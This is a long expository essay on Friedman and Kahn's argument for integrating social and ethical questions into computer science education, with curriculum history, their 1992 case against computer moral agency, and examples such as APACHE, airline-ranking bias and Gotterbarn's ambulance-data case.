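# Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on Teaching Computer Scientists Ethics and Social Impact

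## Friedman, Kahn and the teaching of computer ethics around 1990

Batya Friedman and Peter H. Kahn Jr. are American researchers who argued in the early 1990s that computing students should study social and ethical questions within their technical education. Friedman came to the subject from computer science, and Kahn from education and psychology. *Educating Computer Scientists* (Friedman and Kahn, 1994) is the main statement of their argument. It appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. By then, the professional societies had included the subject in their model curriculum, and US computing departments had to teach it to be accredited. But neither the societies nor the accrediting body had given teachers much help in doing so.

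### The two authors

Friedman earned her first degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and her doctorate in the learning sciences from Berkeley's School of Education in 1988. Kahn's degrees are also from Berkeley. His biography at the non-profit Lifeboat Foundation lists a BA in English (1981), a master's in education (1984) and a doctorate in educational psychology (1988), with human development as his field. Much of his research concerns moral development, or how people come to reason about right and wrong. He has studied environmental moral reasoning in Portugal and judgments about privacy in public places, among other topics. Kahn later became an associate professor of psychology at the University of Washington, where he directed a laboratory on human interaction with nature and technological systems.

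Friedman directed the Interdisciplinary Computer Science Graduate Program at Mills College in Oakland, California. She drew on that experience in an August 1991 conference talk, "Courting Culture in Computer Science", which Bynum, Maner and Fodor published in *Teaching Computer Ethics* with the other papers on teaching from the same meeting. By the time of the talk, she had moved to Colby College in Waterville, Maine, where she was still in the department of mathematics and computer science in 1996.

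Her writings on education from these years begin with school computer rooms and end with university departments:

- 1986: "If I Only Had One More Computer…", a magazine article on sharing out scarce machines in schools.
- 1990: *Moral Responsibility and Computer Technology*, a conference paper on teaching young people to use computers responsibly.
- 1990: *Computing and Social Responsibility*, a collection of course syllabi that she edited with the computer scientist Terry Winograd.
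- 1991: "Social and Moral Development through Computer Use", a journal article.
- 1991: "Courting Culture in Computer Science", the conference talk.
- 1993: Kahn and Friedman, *Control and Power in Educational Computing*, on how teachers might apportion power in computer-based education so as to keep people in control of the machines.
- 1994: *Educating Computer Scientists*, with Kahn.

In 1992, Friedman and Kahn also published a paper on system design and human agency, the capacity to form intentions and act on them. They base moral responsibility on this capacity.

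In her 1990 paper *Moral Responsibility and Computer Technology*, Friedman named four features of computing that can make responsible use harder: people act at a distance, in space and time, from the consequences; they hand decisions over to the machine; they have few settled conventions at first; and their culture has little experience of the technology. Her remedy included letting students govern their own use of the school's computers, and she cited Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist of moral development, on the "just community" approach to moral education. Kahn evidently worked in the same field as Friedman.

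Friedman later collected some evidence on how students think about handing decisions over to computers. For *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), she and Millett interviewed 29 male undergraduate computer science majors and found that 83% attributed decision-making, intentions or both to computers. The sample is small and all male, so the percentage is weak evidence about students in general. The result does suggest that technical training alone had not settled for these students whether computers make decisions or have intentions.

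Friedman is now best known for value sensitive design, a method that accounts for human values throughout the making of a technology. It followed from the same concerns. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, presented a workshop on who should control what in a computer system as a continuation of their earlier work on responsible computing. Their opening case was a colleague, "Jim", who found after his first video conference that neither his new camera nor his microphone had an off switch. He attached an index card to the top of the camera, which he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to mute the microphone. Friedman published an article called "Value-Sensitive Design" in the same year. The research group's own list, Value Sensitive Design's *Publications*, includes a 1997 collection edited by Friedman, a 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and the computer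 scientist Alan Borning, and a 2019 book by Friedman and David Hendry. The 1997 collection reprinted Friedman's 1992 paper with Kahn, which is the plainest link between the early work and the method.

### Computer ethics and the "policy vacuum"

Teachers around 1990 could take a definition of computer ethics from the philosopher James Moor's 1985 essay "What Is Computer Ethics?", which Bynum and colleagues reprinted as background reading. Moor gave the field two tasks, to analyse the nature and social impact of computer technology and to formulate and justify policies for using it ethically. He thought the typical problem comes from a "policy vacuum". Computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, and for some of those choices there is no policy or only one that seems inadequate.

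A policy vacuum often has a conceptual muddle behind it. In Moor's example, people have to decide what a computer program is before they can decide how the law should protect it. If it is the expression of an idea, the traditional protection is copyright; if it is a process, the traditional protection is a patent; and if it is more like an algorithm, perhaps nobody owns it. They also have to decide whether the machine-readable version of a program is a copy of the human-readable one. The answers even affect the facts, since they determine when two programs count as the same one.

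The definition also excludes some wrongs that involve computers. Moor would leave the theft of office computers to general law and ethics, because the computers are incidental and everyone knows which rule applies.

Moor attributed the large number of these vacuums to computers' "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations that connect them. He expected computing to go through two stages, as the Industrial Revolution had. In the first, people use the new machines for standard jobs and ask how well the machines do them. In the second, the machines have become part of the activity, and people have to ask what the activity is for. He illustrated this with the 1984 US presidential election, when television networks used computers to project the winner while voting was still going on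 in more than half the states. The question changed from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is.

The two-stage history was a conjecture, and Moor granted that not everyone would share it, but the definition does not depend on that history. If the central cases are those that no adequate policy covers, a student who has memorised a code of conduct will be badly prepared for them. Moor also observed that ethical disputes surprisingly often depend on disagreements about facts, and in disputes about computers many of those facts are technical.

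At the 1991 conference, Friedman's discussion group recorded that the term "computer ethics" was too restrictive and that the field needed to cover a wider range of social and ethical concerns. Friedman generally wrote of the "social and ethical" together.

### What a computing degree had to contain

Proposals to teach this material were almost twenty years old by then. Horowitz, Morgan and Shaw (1972), in *Computers and Society*, described a course on the effects of computers on society and on the responsibilities of computer scientists. The three authors, from Cornell, the California Institute of Technology and the University of Washington, knew that colleagues elsewhere already taught such courses, but nobody had published an outline. They divided the impact of computers into five parts:

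- political, including government data banks, military uses and opinion polling;
- economic, including computerised credit and the obsolescence of both people and machines;
- cultural, including libraries, teaching by computer and computer art;
- social, including changes in how people see themselves and the prospect of a leisure society;
- moral, including a professional's responsibilities to self, employer and society.

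They suggested lectures for the factual material, with guest speakers, and small groups in which students could voice their own opinions.

Doris Lidtke, a computer scientist who looked back at this outline in 1991, thought that it still covered the important topics and that only the details had changed. The field already had a list of topics, but no general requirement that computing majors study them. Lidtke found that by 1980 many colleges offered courses on computers and society, in history and humanities departments as well as computing, but only some made the course compulsory for computing majors. She wrote that agreement on the need for every computing undergraduate to have some grounding in the field's ethical standards was only a few years old.

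The change is visible in *Computing Curricula 1991*, the model US undergraduate curriculum of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, the field's other main professional society. The joint task force that wrote it added a tenth subject area, "Social, Ethical and Professional Issues". C. Dianne Martin and Hilary Holz, who taught at George Washington University, linked the addition partly to the embarrassment that several well-publicised computer viruses had caused the profession. The task force suggested about 11 hours of lectures on four topics: the historical and social context of computing, the responsibilities of the professional, risks and liabilities, and intellectual property. It also wanted students to do work of their own, such as a short paper on a case of computer misuse or a seminar presentation on a copyright or patent violation.

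Martin and Holz put the core of the degree at 271 hours, so the eleven hours made up only about 4% of it. Yet the same task force named the social and professional context as one of three principles that should frame the entire curriculum, and left each department to work out how to do that in the time allotted. Henry Walker, a computer scientist who has written on computing in liberal arts colleges, notes that the ACM's curricula of 1968, 1978, 1991 and 2001 made no distinction between technical schools, research universities and small colleges like those where Friedman taught.

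Accreditation put some pressure on departments to teach the subject. Huff and Martin (1995) report in *Computing Consequences* that the Computer Science Accreditation Board, which had accredited more than a hundred degree programmes since 1984, had included the social and ethical context in its standards since 1987. Lidtke reported that the rule in force in 1991 required enough work to earn about one credit, which in most US colleges means roughly one class hour a week for a semester, or a third of an ordinary course.

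A department could satisfy both bodies with a stand-alone course on ethics or social impact, or with integrated teaching, in which students take up social and ethical questions within their technical courses. Huff and Martin complained that *Computing Curricula 1991* offered little guidance to the people who would have to teach the new subject, and that earlier guidelines were general and recommended no specific content or teaching methods.

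### The 1991 conference

Some of those people met at the National Conference on Computing and Values, held at Southern Connecticut State University from 12 to 16 August 1991 with support from the National Science Foundation. Its six tracks covered subjects such as privacy, security and software ownership. The teaching track drew the largest attendance, with 48 people signed up on the first day. Friedman's talk was one of four commentaries on the track's main address, by the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum.

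In her talk, Friedman distinguished the formal curriculum from the informal curriculum, a distinction that matters for everything she and Kahn proposed. The formal curriculum is what a department teaches through courses, units and assignments, which she called "structured" activities. The informal curriculum is what students learn about their field from advising, visiting speakers, electronic messages and department policy, which she called "unstructured" activities. She focused mostly on the informal curriculum because she thought teachers often overlook it when they think about the social aspects of computing.

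The official demands of 1991 concerned the formal curriculum, as did most of the gaps the teachers at the conference identified. Keith Miller, the computer scientist who coordinated the track, split the teachers into four groups and wrote up their discussions. Eric Roberts of Stanford moderated Friedman's group, which made the most specific recommendations.

The group's first concern was status. It wanted departments to give the teaching of values more weight in tenure and promotion cases, broaden their idea of who belongs on a computer science faculty, and change what they considered a reasonable research grant. It also wanted a scholarly journal, but its members conceded that no good body of intellectual work yet existed. Miller likewise told researchers that they would have to improve their scholarship to deserve more recognition. Firmer roots in philosophy would bring academic standing,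 but students responded best to applied ethics.

The conference was divided over staffing. "Do we all need to be half computer science and half philosophy?" the group asked, and it suggested joint appointments, team teaching and short training courses. Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist at East Tennessee State University and a member of the group, thought the worry was overdone. In his own paper he argued that a few hours of reading in moral theory would prepare a computer scientist well enough, because ethical decisions in software depend mostly on technical knowledge, professional standards and analogy with past cases. Lidtke wanted more than this, including some understanding of philosophical issues, knowledge of computer science, and the ability to set and mark essays and lead a discussion, though a team could share these skills if necessary. Miller came to a position between the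 two. He thought teachers could not ignore the existing scholarship in ethics, but credited Gotterbarn with convincing him that too much theory could make them useless at applying it.

Participants argued less about the shortage of materials. They asked for textbooks written for different audiences, films, collections of real cases, and ready-made packages for colleagues who felt uncomfortable teaching ethics.

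Evaluation was the weakest point. Roberts's group regarded integrated teaching as the ideal but noted that it often lacked evaluation. The group recommended the method from experience and conviction, before anyone had measured much. Its members stated that exposure to the subject increases students' sensitivity, but they also asked for test instruments, objectives for student achievement and more empirical data.

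Three years later, the complaints were much the same. ImpactCS, a US project begun in 1994 to define what computing students should learn about ethics and social impact, brought together 25 specialists that August. Martin chaired the project's steering committee, which included Friedman, Gotterbarn and Miller. Huff and Martin listed the problems the project was meant to solve. The field had no specific definition of the core content and learning objectives, departments had no strategy for fitting existing materials into existing courses, and most computer science faculty were unaware of the need and lacked the expertise to meet it.

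## Why social questions belong in technical education

Friedman and Kahn's 1994 article offered a case for this teaching to faculty who were unaware of the need for it. Its thesis is probably that computer science "should not drive a wedge between the social and the technical" but should link them through the formal and informal curriculum. That sentence, which also serves as the abstract of a chapter by Martin on service learning, echoes the article's title and names both kinds of curriculum that Friedman had distinguished in 1991.

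dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists the article in a special section on social computing. Other articles in the section dealt with community networks, "low-level users" of computers at work, and science policy after the Cold War. Helen Nissenbaum's "Computing and Accountability" came directly after Friedman and Kahn. Readers therefore met the proposals for teaching within a wider discussion of who controls computers and who answers for them.

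The thesis is a recommendation, and some of the reasons for it are in the authors' other writings. The most important of these is their 1992 paper "Human Agency and Responsible Computing", which Weckert reprinted in *Computer Ethics* (2007). Put together, the reasons make an argument in four steps:

1. Technical choices have social effects. Friedman and Kahn state this in 1992, and their discussion of system design depends on it.
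2. People, not computers, are morally responsible for those effects. This is the main claim of the 1992 paper.
3. Students learn what counts as computing partly from what their teachers include and leave out. Friedman states this in her 1991 talk.
4. A department that teaches the technical and the social apart therefore gives students a false picture of their field. This step is a reconstruction, although Friedman came close to it in 1991. She warned that a technical class with no discussion of social issues can suggest to students that the two should be kept apart.

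The third step is a claim about how people learn, and Friedman supported it from her own experience and that of close colleagues. The first step had better evidence by 1994. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, had given overdoses to cancer patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) called these the most serious computer-related accidents to date, at least among the non-military ones that anyone had admitted. Friedman and Kahn mention the deaths at the start of the 1992 paper and cite the investigation in the 1994 article. Leveson and Turner recommended more training for software engineers and better communication between manufacturers and customers, which better code can't provide.

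### Why computers are not morally responsible

Friedman and Kahn wanted "responsible computing" to mean more than damage control, so they asked what kind of thing can be responsible for an action. They began with a system that monitors patients in intensive care and adjusts their drugs automatically. It may check fewer variables than a doctor at the bedside would, or its programmers may not have allowed for an unusual patient. If the patient gets the wrong drug, is the system itself even partly to blame?

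To answer this, Friedman and Kahn compared two cases in which a falling boulder kills a hiker. In one, the ground shifted and the boulder came loose. In the other, someone who wanted the hiker dead, and who understood what a boulder of that weight would do, freely chose to push it. Both deaths had a cause, but only the second involves moral responsibility, because the person who pushed the boulder acted intentionally. They concluded that nothing can be morally responsible without *intentionality*, which they took to include at least the capacity for beliefs, desires, understanding, intentions and volition.

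Some researchers in artificial intelligence thought machines already met this condition. John McCarthy had claimed that a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot or too cold, and that these beliefs lead it to turn the heater on or off, just as a person's beliefs lead them to put on a sweater. Friedman and Kahn saw two ways of making people and machines equivalent in this respect and rejected both.

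One view reduces people to the level of machines. It holds that human beliefs and choices are "epiphenomenal", meaning that we experience them but they do not cause what we do. Friedman and Kahn admitted that nobody can conclusively disprove this, just as nobody can disprove that they are a brain in a vat, but that is no reason to believe it. If it were true, it would be hard to explain why such experiences arose in our species, and we would have to give up the distinction between accidental and intended harm.

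The other is to raise machines to the level of people, by claiming that computers have, or will have, mental states like ours. Here Friedman and Kahn relied on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for matching them by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker could have written, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer also manipulates symbols by their form, so Searle argues that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

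This gave Friedman and Kahn three propositions:

- intentionality is a necessary condition of moral agency;
- human intentionality plays a real causal role in human action;
- a computer, as people could conceive of one in 1992, cannot have intentionality.

It follows that computers are not moral agents. The conclusion that people are moral agents needs a further premise, because meeting a necessary condition for moral agency may not be sufficient, but few readers would dispute that conclusion. The argument also does not settle which people are responsible for a given harm, and a student who will work in a large team needs some answer to that question.

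The third proposition is the most open to challenge. Friedman and Kahn noted that Searle's argument had drawn 26 published commentaries and a later critique by Churchland and Churchland. They judged that he had defended it well, but did not go through the replies. They also allowed that something other than a biological brain might one day have a mind. The dispute over machine moral agency continues. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, still sees the central issue as whether computers can have the right kind of intentional states, and thinks that neither their wider range of tasks nor their resemblance to human abilities settles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes other authors who have either reconsidered what moral agency is or rethought moral responsibility itself.

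### How a design can obscure responsibility

People may treat computers as moral agents even if they are not. Friedman and Kahn described two distortions that a design can produce. It can put people in mechanical roles, so that they no longer feel responsible for what they do, or it can make the computer look like an agent, so that people hold the computer responsible. They looked for both distortions in three practices.

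The first practice is designing a computer to resemble a person. Researchers had taught beginners to use a text editor by telling them it was like a secretary, and the beginners wrongly assumed it would understand which of their words were commands and which were text. That mistake was harmless, but Friedman and Kahn also cited an experiment by Jenkins that simulated a failure in a nuclear power plant. Although the operators had received instruction on the limits of the expert system helping them, they still expected it to "know" about failures in the cooling system without anyone telling it. Friedman and Kahn preferred interfaces in which the user acts directly on objects, such as dragging a file's icon to a trash can icon, because they make it clear who is acting.

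Delegating decisions can produce both distortions at once. Friedman and Kahn's example was APACHE, a computer model for deciding when to withdraw life support from intensive care patients, which was not yet in clinical use. If the computer makes the decision and switches off the equipment, it looks like a purposeful decision maker to the family and staff, while the doctors can distance themselves from the decision to end a life.

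Some of APACHE's developers recommended that the computer only advise, because doctors often have to consider much besides physiological data. Friedman and Kahn describe how the computer's prediction could still become the decision in practice, without any change to the program. Because APACHE performs well, the staff come to trust it. As its recommendations gain authority in the medical community, staff begin to act on them somewhat automatically. An experienced physician who disagrees then has to challenge the medical community as well as the computer.

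This sequence is imagined, and Friedman and Kahn conceded that little research addressed the question directly. Still, the example strongly supports their view of education. A student taught only to check whether APACHE's predictions were accurate would miss the problem, and greater accuracy would make it worse, because the staff stop making decisions themselves when the system performs well. Friedman and Kahn suggested participatory design, in which future users help to design the system. They cited Thoresen's work with hospital nurses, who helped to define which problems a record-keeping system should solve and how.

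The last practice is delegating instruction. GREATERP, a tutoring program for beginners in the programming language LISP, interrupted students when they entered something it classed as incorrect and made them go back to its own solution, even if theirs might have worked. Friedman and Kahn thought this took away the student's responsibility for learning. They contrasted it with spreadsheets and databases, where students decide when the software is useful and judge the results themselves. They objected to the program's control over students, and did not compare how much students learned with each kind of software.

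### What computing students thought

The 1992 paper ended by calling for evidence about how people actually see computers, because philosophy seldom explains why such problems occur in practice. Friedman and Millett collected some in their 1995 interviews with 29 men at a leading research university in California. The men had a mean age of about 23, and each interview lasted an hour and a half. The researchers had tried to include as many women as men, but too few women had enrolled in the computer science major.

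They asked whether computers can make decisions and have intentions, then presented two cases of computer error. In one, a radiation treatment system overdoses a cancer patient, and in the other, a system that rates job seekers rejects a qualified worker. Each case had three versions: no person took part, a person with little authority or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, operated the system, or a qualified person, such as the attending physician, oversaw it.

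| Students' judgement | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Computers can make decisions | 79% |
| Computers can have intentions | 45% |
| Computers have at least one of these capacities | 83% |
| Computers have both | 41% |
| The computer itself is to blame for the error (average) | 21% |

Whether or not they thought computers make decisions, nearly all the students (95%) justified their answer by pointing out that computers follow rules or lack free will. One thought that following a strict algorithm was still deciding, while another thought the programmer had already made the decisions. The students agreed on the technical facts but disagreed about what a decision is, which is the sort of conceptual muddle Moor had described. Those who credited computers with intentions could not explain why, even when the interviewers pressed them.

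Every student who thought computers make decisions also thought they do so differently from humans, and 77% of those who attributed intentions to computers said these differed from human intentions.

Six students (21%) blamed the computer, and the share did not change significantly between the cases or versions. Of their reasons, 96% referred to the computer's part in the events that led to harm. By contrast, 80% of the reasons for blaming people referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. This suggests that some students blamed the computer only as a cause, as one might blame the loose boulder. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how many thought a computer was morally responsible.

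The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether technical education produced these views or whether a different education would change them. Friedman and Millett concluded that designers should make it clear through the system that a person is responsible for the consequences of using it. Other researchers wanted to exploit people's tendency to treat computers socially by building systems that engage users in a relationship. Both lines of work appear in Friedman's 1997 collection, in a part called "Computers as Persons?", according to the contents list from CSLI Publications.

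### How bias enters through a ranking rule

Bias is another example of how technical choices have social effects, which is the first step in the argument. In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), also in Weckert's collection, Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. Both conditions must hold. A random glitch that lowers one applicant's credit rating is unfair but not systematic, so it is an error and not a bias.

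Friedman and Kahn open with the software that travel agents used to find flights. In the 1980s, the dominant systems were American Airlines' Sabre and United Airlines' Apollo. Most of the airlines complained to the US Justice Department about anticompetitive practices, including alleged bias in the systems. Part of the alleged bias was a rule that ranked a journey higher if a single airline flew every part of it.

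If a traveller flies from Phoenix to New York with American and then on to London, the rule ranks American's London flight above a British airline's, other things being equal, even though the traveller has to change planes and go through customs either way. A foreign airline with few flights inside the United States repeatedly loses places in the ranking this way. The screen made this worse because it showed only two to five options at a time, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Friedman and Nissenbaum thought that even a small advantage could decide whether a competitor survived.

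They then imagined the same rule in a system that covered only airlines with national routes. The rule causes no systematic unfairness there, but it would if someone added international airlines. They call this *emergent bias* because it arises from the context of use after the design is complete. A student can write such a rule correctly in a programming class but be unable to tell from the code whether it is fair. Judging its fairness requires knowing about the airlines, the travel agents and the customers.

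### Is a computer only a tool?

A computer can lack moral agency and still pass on the effects of somebody else's choices. Friedman and Kahn deny that a computer can be responsible for anything, which may seem to support the view that tools are neutral and only their users are responsible. But the user in the airline case is the travel agent, who may honestly want the best flight for the customer and not know how the ranking works. Holding only the travel agent responsible would overlook the people who chose the ranking rule.

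Brey (1998) makes a broader case against neutrality, arguing that design features can contribute to social injustice, coercive power and the loss of freedom. He criticises much work on the ethics of design for confining itself to matters like safety, reliability and liability. Neutralists are right, however, that a design does not fully determine its effects, since emergent bias shows that the same design can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. Users and the organisations that buy a system share responsibility with its designers.

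A programmer's responsibility depends partly on what the programmer could have known. Some of the Therac-25's errors, for example, came from race conditions, faults that appear only when parts of a program run in an unlucky order. Huff and Brown, in *Integrating Ethics into a Computing Curriculum*, think it anachronistic to blame the manufacturer's programmers for these errors, because race conditions were poorly understood in the 1970s. They still blame the manufacturer for many other safety errors. If responsibility depends on knowledge, teaching students about the foreseeable social effects of their work also increases what others can fairly expect of them.

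Leaving everything to the user also has a practical drawback. A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) points out that people can challenge a human decision maker's reasoning, but that an applicant cannot usefully blame a computer and may not know whom to petition instead. Whether there is anyone to petition depends on how people design and install the system.

### Is it political indoctrination?

The other objection is that teachers will use technical classes to promote their politics. Friedman anticipated it in her 1991 talk. She had described education as partly "a process of social transformation", and she knew the phrase was loaded at a time when people were arguing over "political correctness". She replied that objectivity limits this transformation. Under rigorous analysis "not everything goes", because some positions turn out to be indefensible. She said she had no time to develop the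 idea further.

The reply is sound but limited. Analysis can expose a contradiction or a factual error, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias gives students something definite to argue about. But ruling out the indefensible positions may still leave several that reasonable people can defend, and rigour alone can't rank the values behind them. The synopsis on Blackwell's page for *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, Friedman's 1997 collection, includes the question of on what basis some values override others if values such as privacy and freedom of speech are controversial.

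An appeal to universal values would work only if people agreed about what those values require, and Friedman's later work gives a reason to doubt that they do. Friedman and Nissenbaum list a mismatch between the values assumed in a design and those of its users as one source of bias. Their example is mathematics software that rewards individual competition but is used by students whose culture prefers cooperation. A teacher who presents one culture's values as the result of objective analysis could make the same mistake.

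ImpactCS later gave a more modest answer. *Consequences of Computing* sets out ethical and social principles and skills for computing undergraduates and describes them as generally matters of great consensus. They include the principle that populations are always diverse and the skill of identifying the values embedded in a design. Little of this commits a student to a political party. People who agree on these principles can still disagree about a particular system, or about whether privacy should give way to free speech. On such questions, a teacher can fairly require students to get the facts right and answer the best opposing argument, but Friedman's reply does not justify requiring them to reach the teacher's conclusion.

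If Friedman was right about what students infer from silence, leaving social questions out would not make the teaching neutral either. Students would still learn something about what a computer scientist needs to consider, but without the chance to argue about it.

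## Ethics in courses and design projects

A department can include social questions in its formal curriculum through a stand-alone course, short units spread through the technical courses, or design work that students do for real users. Friedman described all three in her 1991 talk, and Mills College had tried the stand-alone course and the design work. She thought a stand-alone course was not enough by itself, and other teachers at the conference shared that view.

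### Stand-alone courses

Friedman thought the stand-alone course was perhaps the most widespread way of teaching the subject. Mills offered two. Non-technical students could take a course about computing and society, while the other course taught technical students what computer professionals owe to society.

Both syllabi appear in *Computing and Social Responsibility*, the collection that Friedman and Winograd (1990) edited for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaigning organisation in Palo Alto. The collection also includes Bynum's course on computer ethics. Friedman's list of the collection's topics goes well beyond professional conduct, ranging from ethics for computer professionals to computers in the arts, the military, education and the third world. Keith Miller thought the organisation's work on syllabi had done a lot to spread useful teaching materials.

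Friedman objected to stand-alone ethics courses because they separate social and ethical concerns from the rest of what students do and learn in computing. She drew this point from research on engineering ethics, citing Baum's *Ethics and Engineering Curricula* (1980). A student could get top marks in such a course without ever considering a social question while designing a database.

This shows at most that the course is insufficient. Friedman did not propose to abolish it, and it has advantages that she did not discuss. Students get a whole term to practise making arguments, one teacher is responsible for the result, and an accrediting body can easily see that the course exists. Her discussion group at the conference admitted that some institutions might have to teach the subject separately for practical reasons. According to Miller, most people in the track thought that all the proposed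 arrangements could be useful and were compatible with one another.

### Units everywhere, or only in design courses

Friedman distinguished two kinds of integrated teaching. Miller had proposed in 1988 that departments put units on social and ethical issues throughout the technical curriculum. Winograd's approach concentrated on the parts of the curriculum where students design systems around people.

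Miller's version needs the cooperation of nearly every teacher in the department. One of the other groups at the conference made a start on a list of what they might cover:

- in operating systems, cases about security, with Clifford Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* as reading;
- in system design, equal access for disabled users, and Aegis, a naval combat system, as a reminder to design for the environment in which people will use the product;
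- in system management, who should have access to what information.

Winograd's version is easier to staff because only a few teachers have to change their courses, and they are probably the ones who already think about users. But a milder form of Friedman's objection applies to it. If students infer what belongs to computing from what each class leaves out, they may conclude that social questions belong to interface design and not to algorithms or databases. Teachers have good reason to prevent this, since the airline ranking rule was a sorting problem that raised social questions.

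### The Mills library project

Mills explored the selective approach in a graduate course on technical communication, in which students designed materials to support computer use in an actual setting. In the 1989–90 academic year the college was automating its library, and the students worked with the library staff to design three things:

- an online map to help patrons find materials and facilities;
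- printed materials to help patrons find their way around the online catalogue;
- printed materials to help librarians understand and carry out the system's back-up procedures.

The back-up instructions show most clearly why this is more than a writing exercise. Even correct instructions can fail if the librarian doesn't understand what a step is for, skips it on a busy evening, and discovers the mistake only when the records are gone. To prevent that, the students would need to know who does the back-up, when, and what that person already understands about computers, none of which is in the technical specification. Friedman said that the teaching emphasised accurate and even elegant design, but also a design and a design process "highly responsive to the human context".

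She gave no results, such as whether patrons used the map, whether the librarians' back-ups improved, or whether the students approached their next technical project differently. The project therefore illustrates the method well but is not evidence that it works.

The project was also limited in what it could teach. The students designed materials to accompany the library system, not the system itself, and they could do this well without anyone raising an ethical disagreement. Donald Gotterbarn's paper for the same conference also used a library example, in which a programmer has to write a database that shows how popular each book is so that the library can decide how many more copies to order. If the database links each book to the borrower's name, it threatens privacy, and people may no longer feel free to read what they want. The library needs only the number of loans for this purpose,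 so a student who notices the problem can avoid it by leaving the names out. To raise a similar question in the Mills project, the teacher would have had to include the catalogue's records as well as its instructions.

Another conference group discussed a case with more conflict, in which a large hospital introduced a new computer system for its nurses. The nurses had insisted on enough power to influence the choice of system, and it met many of their specific needs. But it also changed how they worked and had unexpected limitations, and some nurses resisted it. The group concluded that designers should ideally involve users, but that an institution's existing distribution of power can make this difficult or impossible. It suggested inviting actual users to class and having students play the parts of users, administrators and designers. Role play is a poor substitute for working with a real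 library, but it lets a teacher make sure that students encounter conflicting interests.

### Gotterbarn's technical cases

Gotterbarn objected to stand-alone courses more strongly than Friedman did. He thought a single ethics course, or a special ethics professor, reinforced the mistaken idea that ethics has nothing to do with the practice of computing. He wanted departments to follow engineering, where the accreditation standard called for faculty to include professional concepts in all coursework. Students would meet ethical problems several times in a course, as part of ordinary technical work, and a large senior project could tie the issues together.

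His best example comes from a class on software requirements. A team has to build a system that records how long ambulances take to reach accidents and get patients to hospital. The authorities will use the data to redraw the ambulance districts so that patients arrive sooner. While prototyping, the team finds many trips with no recorded time. In most of these, the patient was in critical condition and the paramedic was too busy keeping them alive to write the time down, so the study is missing the times that matter most.

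In an invented example, a district had three trips, which took 10, 14 and 30 minutes, but nobody recorded the length of the last one. The true average is 18 minutes. If the program discards the incomplete record, the average falls to 12, and if it reads the blank as zero, the average falls to 8. Either way, a district that is slow to get its most urgent patients to hospital looks fast, and the authorities may move ambulances out of it. Choosing between them looks like routine data cleaning, and a programmer could do it in a minute without asking anyone.

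Gotterbarn considered the class's technical discussion of what to do about the missing times to be the teaching of computer ethics itself. Students learn to notice that a problem may exist, find its cause, work out the likely results of several ways of dealing with it, and choose and carry out a workable one. He thought these skills, like other abstract skills, come with practice, so a single class meeting or textbook chapter would not be enough.

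Gotterbarn contrasted this with what he called "pop" computer ethics, courses made up of newspaper stories about viruses, fraud and malfunctioning machines. He thought these courses did harm, because a student with a part-time job programming the library's computer hears about nuclear reactors and concludes that ethics is only relevant to other people's work. He also thought the courses used too many dilemmas, such as one in which a programmer can pay for her mother's medicine only by committing computer fraud. He complained that this has little to do with computing, and that repeated exposure to such cases teaches students that ethical problems have no answers and aren't worth thinking about. He set conditions for a good case, among them that it should concern an issue in computing, contain enough detail for technical analysis, and not have a morally bankrupt protagonist. He also said that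 teachers shouldn't choose a case because it is impossible to resolve.

This is good advice for choosing examples, but applied to the whole subject it excludes much of what interested Friedman. Gotterbarn thought large questions, such as whether to sell computers to countries that support terrorism, were best left to social science or political science classes, but Friedman began her talk with worker surveillance and automated warfare. Gotterbarn's reliance on accepted professional standards also fits badly with Moor's idea of the policy vacuum. Students can reason by analogy from old cases to new ones, as Gotterbarn recommended, but someone still has to show them where the analogy fails.

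He was less convincing on catastrophes. He asked what they have to do with ethical decisions if a mistake caused the harm. One answer is that a mistake can be negligent. Even the ambulance case would involve a mistake if the programmer never looked at the blank records.

Gotterbarn wanted computing staff to do this teaching. He argued that they needed little moral theory. He also cited work by James Rest, a psychologist of moral development, as evidence that case discussions work best when professors and students talk as peers, and inferred that the professor should not be an ethics specialist. That doesn't follow, since a philosopher can also talk to students as a peer, and might know no more than they do about the technical side of the ambulance case.

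### The missing evaluation

Gotterbarn also claimed that studies of business ethics courses at the University of Delaware had proved that integration was the most effective way to teach. Results from business students may not hold for computing students, and the discussion group he and Friedman both belonged to was more cautious. It had complained about the lack of evaluation, and it mentioned some "Exxon studies" only as a plausibility argument.

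The gap probably results from how integrated teaching is organized. A stand-alone course has its own examination, and its teacher has to give every student a mark. If a department spreads ten hours of ethics over eight courses, each teacher has an hour or so to assess and no one sees the whole. Friedman liked that students do not experience integrated ethics as a separate subject, but this also makes the effects of the teaching hard to isolate. A department could even claim to integrate ethics everywhere while teaching very little of it, and nobody would necessarily notice.

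### The ImpactCS framework

Before anyone could evaluate the teaching, the field needed some agreement on what students should learn, which ImpactCS tried to provide. Friedman was one member of its steering committee, so the result is at most partly hers.

Huff and Martin describe a framework with three dimensions: the technology, the level of social analysis, and the ethical issue. The committee specified two of them:

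| Level of social analysis | Topic of ethical analysis |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Individual responsibility |
| Communities and groups | Professional responsibility |
| Organisations | Quality of life |
| Cultures | Use of power |
| Institutional sectors | Risks and reliability |
| Nations | Property rights |
| Global | Privacy |
| | Equity and access |
| | Honesty and deception |

Any level can combine with any topic, which gives 63 combinations for each technology. The committee left the list of technologies open because a fixed list would soon be out of date. It did sketch which combinations might matter for four examples, including medical technology and artificial intelligence.

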